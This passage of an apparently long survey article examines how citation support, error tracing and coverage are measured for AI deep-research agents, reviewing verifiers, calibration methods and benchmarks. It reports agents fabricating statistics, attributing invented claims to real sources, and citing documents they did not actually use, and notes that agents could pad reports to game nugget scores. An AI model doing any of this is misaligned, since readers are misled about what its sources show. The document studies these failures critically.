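| Opposite | in the gut of these mice, a protein was most abundant in the colon | the protein was not observed in the gut |
| Entity error | diabetic retinopathy is the leading cause of blindness in working-age adults | diabetic macular oedema is one of the leading causes |
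| Over-generalisation | analysing sentiment on Twitter is difficult | analysing sentiment on all social media is difficult |
| Over-specific | studies used a median of five focus groups, with a range of 1 to 96 | three focus groups is a recommended number |
| Partial evidence | a study of body mass index, heart disease and stroke | high body mass index raises the risk of heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer |
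| No evidence | how male moths choose between females | organic materials are useful in electronic devices |
| Tortured phrase | machine learning algorithms | "device getting to know algorithms" |

People make these errors too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals, which estimated that 25.4% of quotations misrepresented their source, 11.9% of them seriously. The researchers who ran the focus-group survey later checked 205 articles that cited it and found that about half had turned its description of common practice into a recommendation. This example fits "over-specific" rather loosely, since the survey made no recommendation. The moth paper received thousands of irrelevant citations because of a fault in the system that resolves article identifiers.

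Liu and colleagues gave eight language models each citing sentence with the relevant passage from the source. When the models could reason before answering, their macro-F1 was 0.92 to 0.97 for separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but only 0.47 to 0.60 for choosing among all ten labels. They nearly always recognised a source with no relevant evidence (F1 of 0.92 to 0.99). Partial evidence was much harder to identify (0.19 to 0.43), though the dataset has only 25 examples of it.

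The high scores for telling correct citations from incorrect ones probably overstate how well these models would check a real report. Nearly half of the incorrect citations have no evidence, which is the easiest case. Annotators also created the dataset's errors by altering correct sentences, and the models always received the right passage.

Some of the apparent mistakes are disagreements about how strict to be. One citing sentence stated that a dataset had 300 more annotations than an earlier one, when the difference was 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated 278 and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, but the annotators had marked it as a numeric error. Many readers would agree with the model. An evaluator should specify in the judge's instructions how much rounding is acceptable, or different judges will apply different limits.

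### Small models and large judges

A verifier decides whether a source supports a claim. It can be a general LLM judge or, as in ALCE, a much smaller entailment model that tests whether one text implies another. Goo and colleagues compared five verifiers on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. The five were GPT-4o, the checker from OpenScholar, the widely used evaluation tool RAGAS, the entailment model DeBERTa-NLI, and AttrScore-3B, a three-billion-parameter model trained to check attribution.

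| Verifier | Supported claims it passes | Unsupported claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The verifiers look very different here, but much of the difference comes from where each one sets its threshold. Three of them also produce a continuous score, so they can be compared without one. The probability that a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one was 0.88 for AttrScore-3B, 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI and 0.87 for GPT-4o. These differences are well within the margin of error for 208 examples. On this test, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor was as good as a large commercial one. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show that small models match the best current judges.

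Goo and colleagues then ran the five verifiers on the same answers from four open models, some of which used the prompts of OpenScholar or PaperQA2, another agent for scientific literature. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending mainly on the verifier. The same agent can therefore look several times more reliable with a lenient verifier than with a strict one.

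The verifiers also disagreed about which citations were bad. Goo and colleagues measured agreement on 300 cited sentences, separately for each label. Agreement on "unsupported" is twice the number of sentences that both verifiers flag, divided by the sum of the numbers that each flags. It was between 0.27 and 0.30 for the three pairs of verifiers, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for "supported". Different thresholds for flagging a sentence can cause low agreement on their own. If one verifier flags 3 sentences in 100 and another flags 18, their agreement is only 6/21, or 0.29, even if the second flags every sentence the first does. Whatever the cause, users should not treat one verifier's list as the list of bad citations.

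### Correcting a measured support rate

If the verifier's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the overall support rate. Let p be the true share of supported claims, r the share of supported claims that the verifier passes and s the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Its false-negative rate is then 1 − r and its false-positive rate is 1 − s. The measured support rate is

m = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

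because the verifier passes some supported claims and, wrongly, some unsupported ones. Solving for p gives

p = (m + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Suppose that sources support 80 of a report's 100 claims. With the SciFact error rates, AttrScore-3B would pass 72 of the 80 supported claims and about 9 of the 20 unsupported ones. The measured rate would be 81%, which is close to the true 80% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. GPT-4o would pass about 37 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, for a measured rate of 38%. The formula corrects both measured rates to 80%.

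The next table adds a second report with a true support rate of 60%:

| Verifier | Measured when 80% is true | Measured when 60% is true | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 81.2% | 72.4% | 8.8 points |
| OpenScholar's checker | 41.6% | 33.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 30.8% | 7.6 points |
| RAGAS | 24.8% | 19.6% | 5.2 points |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 20.6% | 16.2% | 4.4 points |

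Every verifier ranks the two reports correctly but shrinks the difference between them, because the measured difference is the true difference times r + s − 1. A 20-point difference between two agents becomes 9 points or less. The ranking is this reliable only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates for both agents. If one agent paraphrases heavily and the other copies its sources, a strict verifier will probably reject more of the first agent's supported claims.

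The correction is also sensitive to errors in r and s. Goo and colleagues measured r for AttrScore-3B as 0.90 on one part of SciFact and 0.94 on another. If the measured rate is 81.2% and s is unchanged, the corrected rate is 80% when r is 0.90 and 73% when r is 0.94.

A bigger danger is using error rates from one kind of text to correct results from another, as Goo and colleagues' own figures show. If DeBERTa-NLI passed only 25% of supported claims in the agents' answers, it could not pass more than 25% of all claims, but it passed at least 82%. Putting 0.82 into the formula gives an impossible true support rate of about 360%. The verifier must have been far more lenient on these answers than on SciFact, perhaps because the agents' sentences stay closer to their sources. This also weakens Goo and colleagues' explanation that strict verifiers report more unsupported citations mostly because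 they reject good ones. That may be true, but we can't use the SciFact error rates to estimate the size of the effect.

The safest approach is to label a random sample of the claims in the reports under test. People check some claims that the verifier passed and some that it rejected, and the evaluator calculates

p = m × (share of passed claims that are supported) + (1 − m) × (share of rejected claims that are supported)

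If the verifier passes 70% of claims, and people find support for 90% of the passed claims they check and 40% of the rejected ones they check, the corrected rate is 0.63 + 0.12 = 75%. This calculation avoids using error rates from another dataset, but it corrects only the overall rate and does not identify which unchecked claims are mislabeled.

### Limiting the errors that get through

For individual citations, Goo and colleagues propose choosing the verifier's threshold from human-labelled examples so that it catches a set share of the unsupported ones. The method is called split-conformal calibration. The evaluator collects n citations that people have labelled unsupported, runs the verifier on them and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the evaluator takes the score in position

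k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and flags every new citation whose score is no higher.

With 25 labelled examples and a target of 90%, k is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, rounded up to 24. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to land in any of the 26 positions among the 25 scores, so it falls at or below the 24th score with probability 24/26, or 92%. Goo and colleagues observed 92% in practice, while a simpler threshold that didn't correct for sample size caught only 85%. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the verifier is, but a poor verifier will also flag many good citations. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a threshold set from an unlucky sample can still catch less than 90%.

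The guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, and it can fail badly if they don't. Goo and colleagues calibrated on passages taken from the right paper that didn't answer the question, which are fairly easy to reject. When they applied the threshold to unsupported claims from SciFact, which are harder to reject, it caught 37% of them instead of the target 90%. If 10 of a report's 100 citations were unsupported, about 6 would get through instead of 1. With the target raised to 98%, the threshold still caught only 61%.

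With the easier calibration, the method flagged about 3% of cited sentences from OpenScholar and 6% from PaperQA2, few enough for a person to review quickly. Goo and colleagues state that recalibrating on realistic errors restores the guarantee but makes the method flag more sentences. A developer would therefore need to collect enough of the agent's own unsupported citations, which takes a lot of human checking when they are rare.

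### Human labels contain errors too

Both the correction and the guarantee assume that human labels are correct. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this assumption is justified. TREC is a long-running series of search-system evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. Trained NIST assessors and GPT-4o labelled sentences from 45 sets of answers as fully, partially or not supported by the first passage they cited.

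On 22 topics, assessors labeled 6,742 sentences without seeing GPT-4o's labels and chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of them. The label counts imply that chance alone would produce 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33. The assessors were stricter, finding no support for 35% of sentences, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. On another 14 topics, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement was 72%. Some of that increase probably comes from anchoring on the suggested label, so tests of an LLM judge should hide its labels from the annotators.

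Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 of the disagreements to another person, who did not see the earlier labels. For the topics labelled from scratch, this person chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the assessor's 31% of the time. If we treat this person's labels as correct and assume that GPT-4o and the assessor were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o was right on about 78% of all sentences and the assessors on about 70%. This rough estimate depends on one person's judgement, but it suggests that when a model's label differs from a human's, the human's label is often wrong.

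The assessors and GPT-4o made different mistakes. Assessors overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seem to have relied on their own knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, missed details at the end of a sentence, and rated passages as partial support when they only shared a theme with the claim. Where GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors. Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since they may make the same errors.

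For comparing whole systems, these errors mattered less. The rankings based on human labels and on GPT-4o's labels had a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

### When a judge trusts an incomplete record

Some checks give the judge both a source's text and information about the source, such as whether a newer version has replaced it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when that information is incomplete. They used internet technical standards because the publisher keeps an exact record of which document replaced which.

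In each faulty answer, the cited standard had already been replaced by the date in question. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, without any sentence stating the replacement. In some conditions it also received a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old documents as in force. The judges caught this many of those 24 faults:

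| Judge | Texts only | With the incomplete record | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it, and raised no objection in most of the cases it missed. The drop also occurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference.

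With the warning, three judges again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but their false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers citing documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of these answers with the texts alone. It flagged none with the incomplete record, which was accurate about these documents, and 8 again once the warning was added. The warning apparently made the judges disregard the record and go back to the texts, when they could have considered both for each answer.

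The test covers one collection of documents and one kind of error, but checking literature reports carries a similar risk. A judge given a list of retracted papers may stop looking for signs of retraction in the papers themselves, and the list is unlikely to be complete. Shah and colleagues' method can test for this with little effort, by deleting some known entries from the list and counting how many the judge still catches.

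## Finding the step where an unsupported statement entered

A citation recall of 59% means many of a report's claims lack support, but it doesn't show a developer what to fix. Many research agents divide the work among several language models. A searcher condenses the pages that a search engine returns, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. The searcher may have invented a claim, or the orchestrator may have dropped a citation, and improving one won't correct the other's error.

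Each handoff can also change the text. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through five stages without any record of their sources. The share of outputs that still meant the same as the original claim fell from 74.7% after the first stage to 62.7% after the fifth, while the score for unsupported details rose from 0.207 to 0.311. About a quarter of the claims had already changed at the first stage, so even a short chain of agents can change the meaning of many claims.

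### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare each agent's sentences with the material that agent received. They assume that this material is correct, so an agent is responsible only for passing it on accurately and keeping its citations. For each sentence, an LLM judge (GPT-5 mini) works through these steps:

1. Copy every passage from the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
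2. Identify the citations that belong to each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without citations. If the others no longer support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
4. Identify the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is **uncited output**.
5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is **insufficient citations**. Otherwise, the sentence is correct.

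A statement labeled a "hallucination" in this scheme can still be true. One AI-Q report cited a Japanese study for details that were missing from the orchestrator's inputs, although some of them appear in the study. The judge also stops at the first failure, so if a sentence is both partly invented and uncited, the judge labels it only as a hallucination.

The last step fails a sentence if a note cites two papers for a finding and the orchestrator keeps only one, even when that paper is enough to support the finding. This strictness may inflate individual agents' error rates. It matters less for errors in the final report, because the evaluator traces only sentences that have already failed an ordinary citation recall check against the original sources.

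To trace such a sentence, the evaluator first applies the five steps to the orchestrator. If the evaluator finds an error there, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. Otherwise, the evaluator uses the supporting passages to identify which agent supplied the text, then repeats the steps for that agent. The search ends when the evaluator finds an error or reaches an original document.

For example, AI-Q, Nvidia's research agent, wrote in a report that large investors linked to public pensions hold 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure, while the reserve funds of public pension systems hold around 9%. The sentence cites a 2023 OECD report that does not support those figures.

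- **Orchestrator.** A researcher's note contains the same figures and cites the same OECD report. The orchestrator repeated both accurately, so its sentence passes every step and the evaluator moves on to the researcher.
- **Researcher.** The figures appear in other documents that the researcher received, so it did not invent them. But its note cites only the OECD report. When the judge sets aside the passages from other sources, nothing supports the figures, and the verdict is insufficient citations.

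The repair is to make the researcher cite the documents it used. An evaluator who examined only the orchestrator would have found nothing wrong.

Tracing can also uncover an invented claim that a later agent has made harder to recognise. In another AI-Q run, a researcher agent made up a scheduling feature for Google's Kubernetes service, including commands, and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague recommendation and kept the citation.

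### Where the errors began in three systems

Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on *DeepResearch Bench* in May 2026. They used 20 questions from the benchmark and sampled up to ten sentences per system for each question.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the reports | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
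| Researcher's sentences with an error | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator's sentences with an error | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Report errors that are hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

AI-Q's orchestrator made errors less than half as often as its researcher, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. This is partly because many of the researcher's errors never reach the report.

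The order of the search also helps explain the orchestrator's 84.7% share of errors. If a researcher invents a finding and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the evaluator attributes the error to the orchestrator and stops, even though restoring the citation would leave the claim unsupported. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors to which the orchestrator contributed, and repairing the orchestrator would probably remove a smaller share. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator fails so often that the search hardly ever gets past it. Continuing down the chain after the first error would show how many claims have more than one fault.

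Different kinds of error may need different repairs. Citation errors make up 70% of the errors at AI-Q's orchestrator and 99% at MS-Agent's. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cite the identifiers of its internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader, so Hirsch and colleagues discard those citations. A short program that replaced each identifier with the note's sources could fix many of these errors without changing any model.

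TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attributed invented statistics to real sources. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, at every stage, whereas the other two systems use GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 as the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model's capability matters more than how the agents are arranged. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the models within one system.

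Agents that summarized one page at a time made the fewest errors. Errors appeared in 0.9% of the sentences in summaries by MS-Agent's searcher and 14.9% of those in TrajectoryKit's page summaries. AI-Q's search service, which combines up to three results in one summary, had errors in 62.0% of sentences. The models also differ, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

### Checking the method and repairing AI-Q

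Human annotators labelled 50 AI-Q sentences with the same categories, plus one for sentences that need no citation. Two people labelled each sentence independently (Cohen's kappa of 0.71), and a third resolved disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final label on 76% of sentences (95% confidence interval about 63% to 86%), with a kappa of 0.62.

The annotators and the judge also chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. Hirsch and colleagues argue that these two checks validate the tracing, because it depends only on what they test. But errors accumulate from one agent to the next. If the judge finds the right passages 75% of the time at each agent, independently, it finds them at two agents in a row only 56% of the time. The annotators' instructions also describe only the inputs of the report's writer, so the checks provide little evidence of how well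 the method judges researchers and searchers. The results are good enough to help a developer choose which agent to work on, but individual verdicts need checking.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two repairs on AI-Q, separately. One adds a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt that forbids information without citations. The other replaces the researchers' notes with raw snippets from the pages they cite, since only 3.8% of snippets had errors. These are the results on 50 questions, with standard errors; RACE is a score for overall report quality:

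| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both repairs raised recall by about five points without lowering quality. They take little enough work to be worth trying, but the paper's description of the gain as substantial is too strong. Five points is not much more than the standard errors, and the original system's recall differed by nearly six points between the 20-question and 50-question tests. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might show more clearly whether the repairs raise recall, but the paper doesn't report one.

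The added instruction also seems to have replaced some citation errors with others. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds of citation error grew from 22% to 47%. The orchestrator probably began to cite sources for sentences it would previously have left uncited, but the sources were often insufficient.

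Some losses do not lower citation recall, so tracing cannot find them. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) created 100 cases in which several pages repeat a claim that comes from one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged the origin correctly in 97 cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. A recall check could pass these answers because the cited pages make the claim. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary reduced the number of such answers to 3.

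### Comparing the whole trace with the retrieved documents

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, compare an agent's statements with the documents it retrieved. They don't need to know which internal agent wrote each statement, so they can test commercial products that show part of their trace on a web page.

The method splits each trace into single claims and single planned actions, and each question into separate requirements. The evaluator first checks each claim in the report against the documents it cites. If those documents don't support the claim, the evaluator searches everything else the agent retrieved. It labels the error a misattribution if it finds support there and a fabrication if it doesn't. For claims made during the research, the evaluator starts with all the retrieved documents, then considers whether the claim follows from earlier supported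 claims. A separate check determines whether each planned action departs from the user's request or builds on an earlier hallucination.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Requirements neglected | Actions built on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
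| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Salesforce's open-source agent would benefit most from matching claims to sources more accurately, while OpenAI's agent has a bigger problem with invented claims. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 questions for causing the most hallucinations in two other agents and altered the other 25 so that no answer existed, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

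For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the trace. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents need to correct errors early, which is sensible, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. They link two hallucinated claims when the earlier one implies the later one, which can happen because the agent repeats itself. Early claims also have more chances to be linked because more claims follow them. At most 1.8% of planned actions built on a hallucination, according to the more direct measure in the table.

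The claim checker was right on 95.2% of examples from FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, and 87.3% of examples from SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. Two annotators also reviewed 20 traces containing about 8,800 claims, actions and other units, with a kappa of 0.83. Zhan and colleagues used the annotators' corrections to revise the evaluator over three rounds, and the share of reviewed units with discrepancies fell from 71% to 4%. If the later rounds reused the same traces, as the description suggests, the evaluator may do worse on new ones.

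### Asking a model to find the harmful step

A simpler approach is to give a language model the whole trace and ask where the error occurred. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, TELBench, to test this. They ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 short-answer tasks, which produced 2,790 traces. They divided each trace into spans, stretches of work with a single local aim, such as a search or a comparison.

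Experts marked the harmful spans, starting from candidates proposed by two language models. A span is harmful when the agent treats an unsupported claim as settled and relies on it, so one mistake can produce several harmful spans. A failed search or a tentative guess does not count as an error. Harmful spans appeared in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer.

TELBench uses 1,000 of the traces, which average 12 spans each. Wang and colleagues developed a procedure called DRIFT and compared models using it with models working alone. DRIFT lists the agent's claims, notes where the agent first relied on each one, checks the evidence and marks the spans that depend on unsupported claims.

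| Model | F1, alone | F1, with DRIFT | First error found, alone | First error found, with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT helps, but even the best combination found the first harmful span in fewer than a quarter of traces. The best result on the 400 hardest traces was 12.0%. The abstract reports improvements of up to 30 percentage points in both measures, but the overall gain in finding the first error was at most 13.4 points. Every trace in the test contains an error, so the results don't show how often a model would report an error in a sound trace.

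*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar difficulties with 693 traces from general-purpose agents. The best of 13 models identified the responsible step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Human annotators initially agreed on 77.9% of steps. The benchmark is harder than a random sample would be because it excludes traces on which four language models all gave the same verdict.

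AgentHallu defines the responsible step as the earliest step that, if corrected, would make the final answer right. Finding this step is closer to what a developer needs than finding the last agent that made an error. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) applies the same idea by editing out a hallucination and letting the agent continue. A literature report has no single right answer, but an evaluator could correct a researcher's note, run the orchestrator again and check whether the claim is now supported.

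### Was the cited source used?

Finding a supporting passage among an agent's inputs does not show that the model used it. The model may have written the claim from what it learned in training and then cited a passage that happened to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced the statement. For example, a citation to a page naming Berlin as Germany's capital is correct for that fact, but it is faithful only if the model relied on the page.

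Some systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, so their citations can't be faithful in this sense. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with citing during writing and finds a trade-off between how much of the answer has citations and how often those citations are correct.

Even when a model cites documents as it writes, it may not have used them to produce its answer. Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to give cited answers, answer questions from five documents. They then copied a few words of each answer into a different document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

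Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on smaller models and added a control run without the copied words. The control matters most for documents that the answer already cited, because their control rate is 100% if any citation in the new answer counts, so a high rate with the copied words isn't evidence that they had an effect. For relevant but uncited documents, the control rate was essentially zero. The copied words attracted the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

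Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered document may just be following the instruction to answer from the documents, since the altered document does contain the words. The experiment also shows only how a model chooses its citation, since the answer itself could still have come from the original document.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly where an answer came from. They replace a fact, such as a date, in all the retrieved passages and ask the question again. A model that still gives the old date relied on memory instead of the passages. The share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation.

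The rates depend on how plausible the new date is. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. There is good reason to doubt a date that is more than a century off. In about a quarter of its cases, this model reported both dates and flagged a problem with the source, which may be the most useful response.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models could not distinguish claims written from memory and claims based on the passages. They attribute this to the writing models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explains why a support check cannot separate the two kinds of claim in ordinary use, where the source supports the claim either way. But in the experiment, the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory, so a good verifier should have rejected those claims.

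A reader can still use a correct but unfaithful citation to check the claim. Faithfulness matters more to a developer, because an agent that writes from memory may repeat an outdated result even after its search has found the correction. *ProvenAI* (2026) offers a test of faithfulness, which is to remove a source and check whether the answer or its citations change. For a long report, this test would require a new run for every source tested, with enough repeats to separate the effect of the source from ordinary variation between runs.

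## Scoring coverage, relevance and overall quality

A report can pass every citation check and still leave out the most important study in its field. To notice the omission, an evaluator needs a standard for what the report should contain. The standard can be a list of facts, a list of requirements, or another report.

### Facts the report should contain

A nugget is a single fact that a good report should contain, often written as a question with accepted answers. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) uses nuggets in ARGUE, a framework for scoring reports written from a fixed collection of documents. Mayfield and colleagues planned ARGUE for the report-writing task of NeuCLIR, a TREC track on searching across languages. A human assessor writes the nuggets and links every accepted answer to the documents that contain it. Mayfield and colleagues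 want people to do this work because nuggets and answers written by a model could favour reports from similar models.

In the paper's example, a journalist asks when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the box-office record and what the studios did to win it. The assessor wrote five nuggets. A 16-sentence machine-written report answers three of them, so its nugget recall is 60%. It omits the years in which *Avatar* first took the record and later regained it.

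Precision is calculated over sentences rather than nuggets. A sentence gains credit if it answers a nugget and cites a document linked to that answer. It counts against the report if the cited document doesn't support it. The calculation leaves out introductions, summaries and correctly cited facts that match no nugget. In the example, only five of the 16 sentences count, and all five are correct, so precision is 100%.

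One of those five sentences dates *Endgame*'s record to July 2019. Changing it has these effects:

| What the sentence does | Nugget recall | Sentence precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right date (found) | 3/5 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% |
| Is missing from the report (missed) | 2/5 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Gives a date its source contradicts (wrong) | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Gives another correct, cited fact instead | 2/5 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |

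A wrong answer lowers both scores, while a missed one lowers only recall. An additional fact that the assessor didn't list doesn't lower either score, because Mayfield and colleagues regard nuggets as one person's opinion of what matters. This is fair to the writer, but it lets an agent add cited facts without being penalized, in the hope that some match a nugget. Mayfield and colleagues suggest a length limit to discourage this.

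The paper's example is more lenient than its rules, which penalise an uncited claim the first time it appears. The report in the example mentions re-releasing *Endgame* with extra content before any sentence cites a source for it, but the assessor ignored the uncited sentence. Counting it would lower precision to 5/6, or 83%.

In DeepScholar-Bench, Patel and colleagues apply the idea without an assessor. An agent receives the abstract of a recent conference paper and writes a related-work section for it. A language model extracts nuggets from the paper's own related-work section, and coverage is the share of them that the agent's version contains. The main test used 63 papers from April to June 2025. Newer papers can replace these later, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers in training.

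OpenAI's agent had the highest nugget coverage, but it was only 39%, even though the judge preferred the agent's organisation to the human authors' in 86% of comparisons. Poor search explains some of the missing facts. When Patel and colleagues gave one version of their system the important references from the human-written section, its coverage rose from 31% to 53%. Some of the remaining 47% may be facts that another good author would also have left out. An agent that replaces some of the human author's papers with equally relevant ones loses as many nuggets as an agent that just omits them. Extra text can't lower coverage, since the number of nuggets is fixed.

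The benchmark's overall score is less useful than its separate scores. It is the geometric mean of seven scores, so one very low score reduces it sharply. OpenAI's agent came first with 0.309. A version of Patel and colleagues' system running on GPT-4.1 and o3 got 0.285, despite similar coverage and much better citation scores. It ranked lower because one of the seven scores measures how often other papers have cited the report's sources, and it got 0.007 on that score while OpenAI's agent got 0.124. Without that score, the overall scores would be 0.53 for Patel and colleagues' system and 0.36 for OpenAI's agent.

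### Lists of requirements

A rubric can ask for comparisons or recommendations as well as facts. In ScholarQA-CS2, language models write the rubric items, and the benchmark pools them and merges those that overlap. A judge then scores how well the report covers the merged list. The judge also flags paragraphs that don't help answer the question, and the relevance score is the share left unflagged. Coverage and relevance together make up half of the total score, and cit

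ations make up the other half.

Pooling reduces the influence of any single model's list, but a report still gets no credit for a point that none of the models listed. The relevance score penalizes padding, which coverage alone does not, but it depends on how the report is divided into paragraphs. A report with 20 paragraphs, two of them irrelevant, scores 90%. If the agent merged those two into relevant paragraphs, the judge might flag nothing and the score would be 100%.

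*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 101 questions and 2,593 criteria, with every criterion written by people. Three people worked on each question in turn. Sharma and colleagues call them experts, but their definition requires a strong scientific or technical background and skill at designing such tasks. It does not require specialist knowledge of the question's subject.

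Each criterion has a weight w between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. The judge sets m to 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The score is

score = Σ w × m / (sum of the positive weights)

One question is whether social media has done more good than harm. Three of its criteria are that the report covers at least five areas of society (+5), mentions a policy response (+3), and makes sweeping statements without citations (−4). On these three alone, a report that meets the first, misses the second and partly meets the third scores (5 − 2)/8, or 38%.

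Sharma and colleagues also use a stricter version that counts "partly" as "no". In this example it raises the score to 5/8, or 63%, because the fault marked "partly" no longer counts. But across the whole benchmark it lowered scores, from 67.7% to 61.5% for Google's agent and from 66.4% to 59.7% for OpenAI's.

When a language model expanded each criterion in these rubrics with definitions and examples, the judges' agreement with human labels fell from a macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The human labels were probably for the original wording, which would explain part of the fall, since the added details make a criterion harder to meet. But short examples written by people raised agreement slightly, so a few well-chosen examples seem to work better than a long explanation.

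An unexpected insight gets no credit under these rubrics unless a criterion is broad enough to include it. It isn't penalized either, unless the judge matches it to a negative criterion, such as one about going off topic.

*DeepResearch Bench II*, the successor to Du and colleagues' benchmark, extracts its criteria from one expert report per task, according to *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The criteria are therefore based on something a professional actually wrote, but they require every agent to discuss what that expert chose to discuss.

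### Scores relative to a reference report

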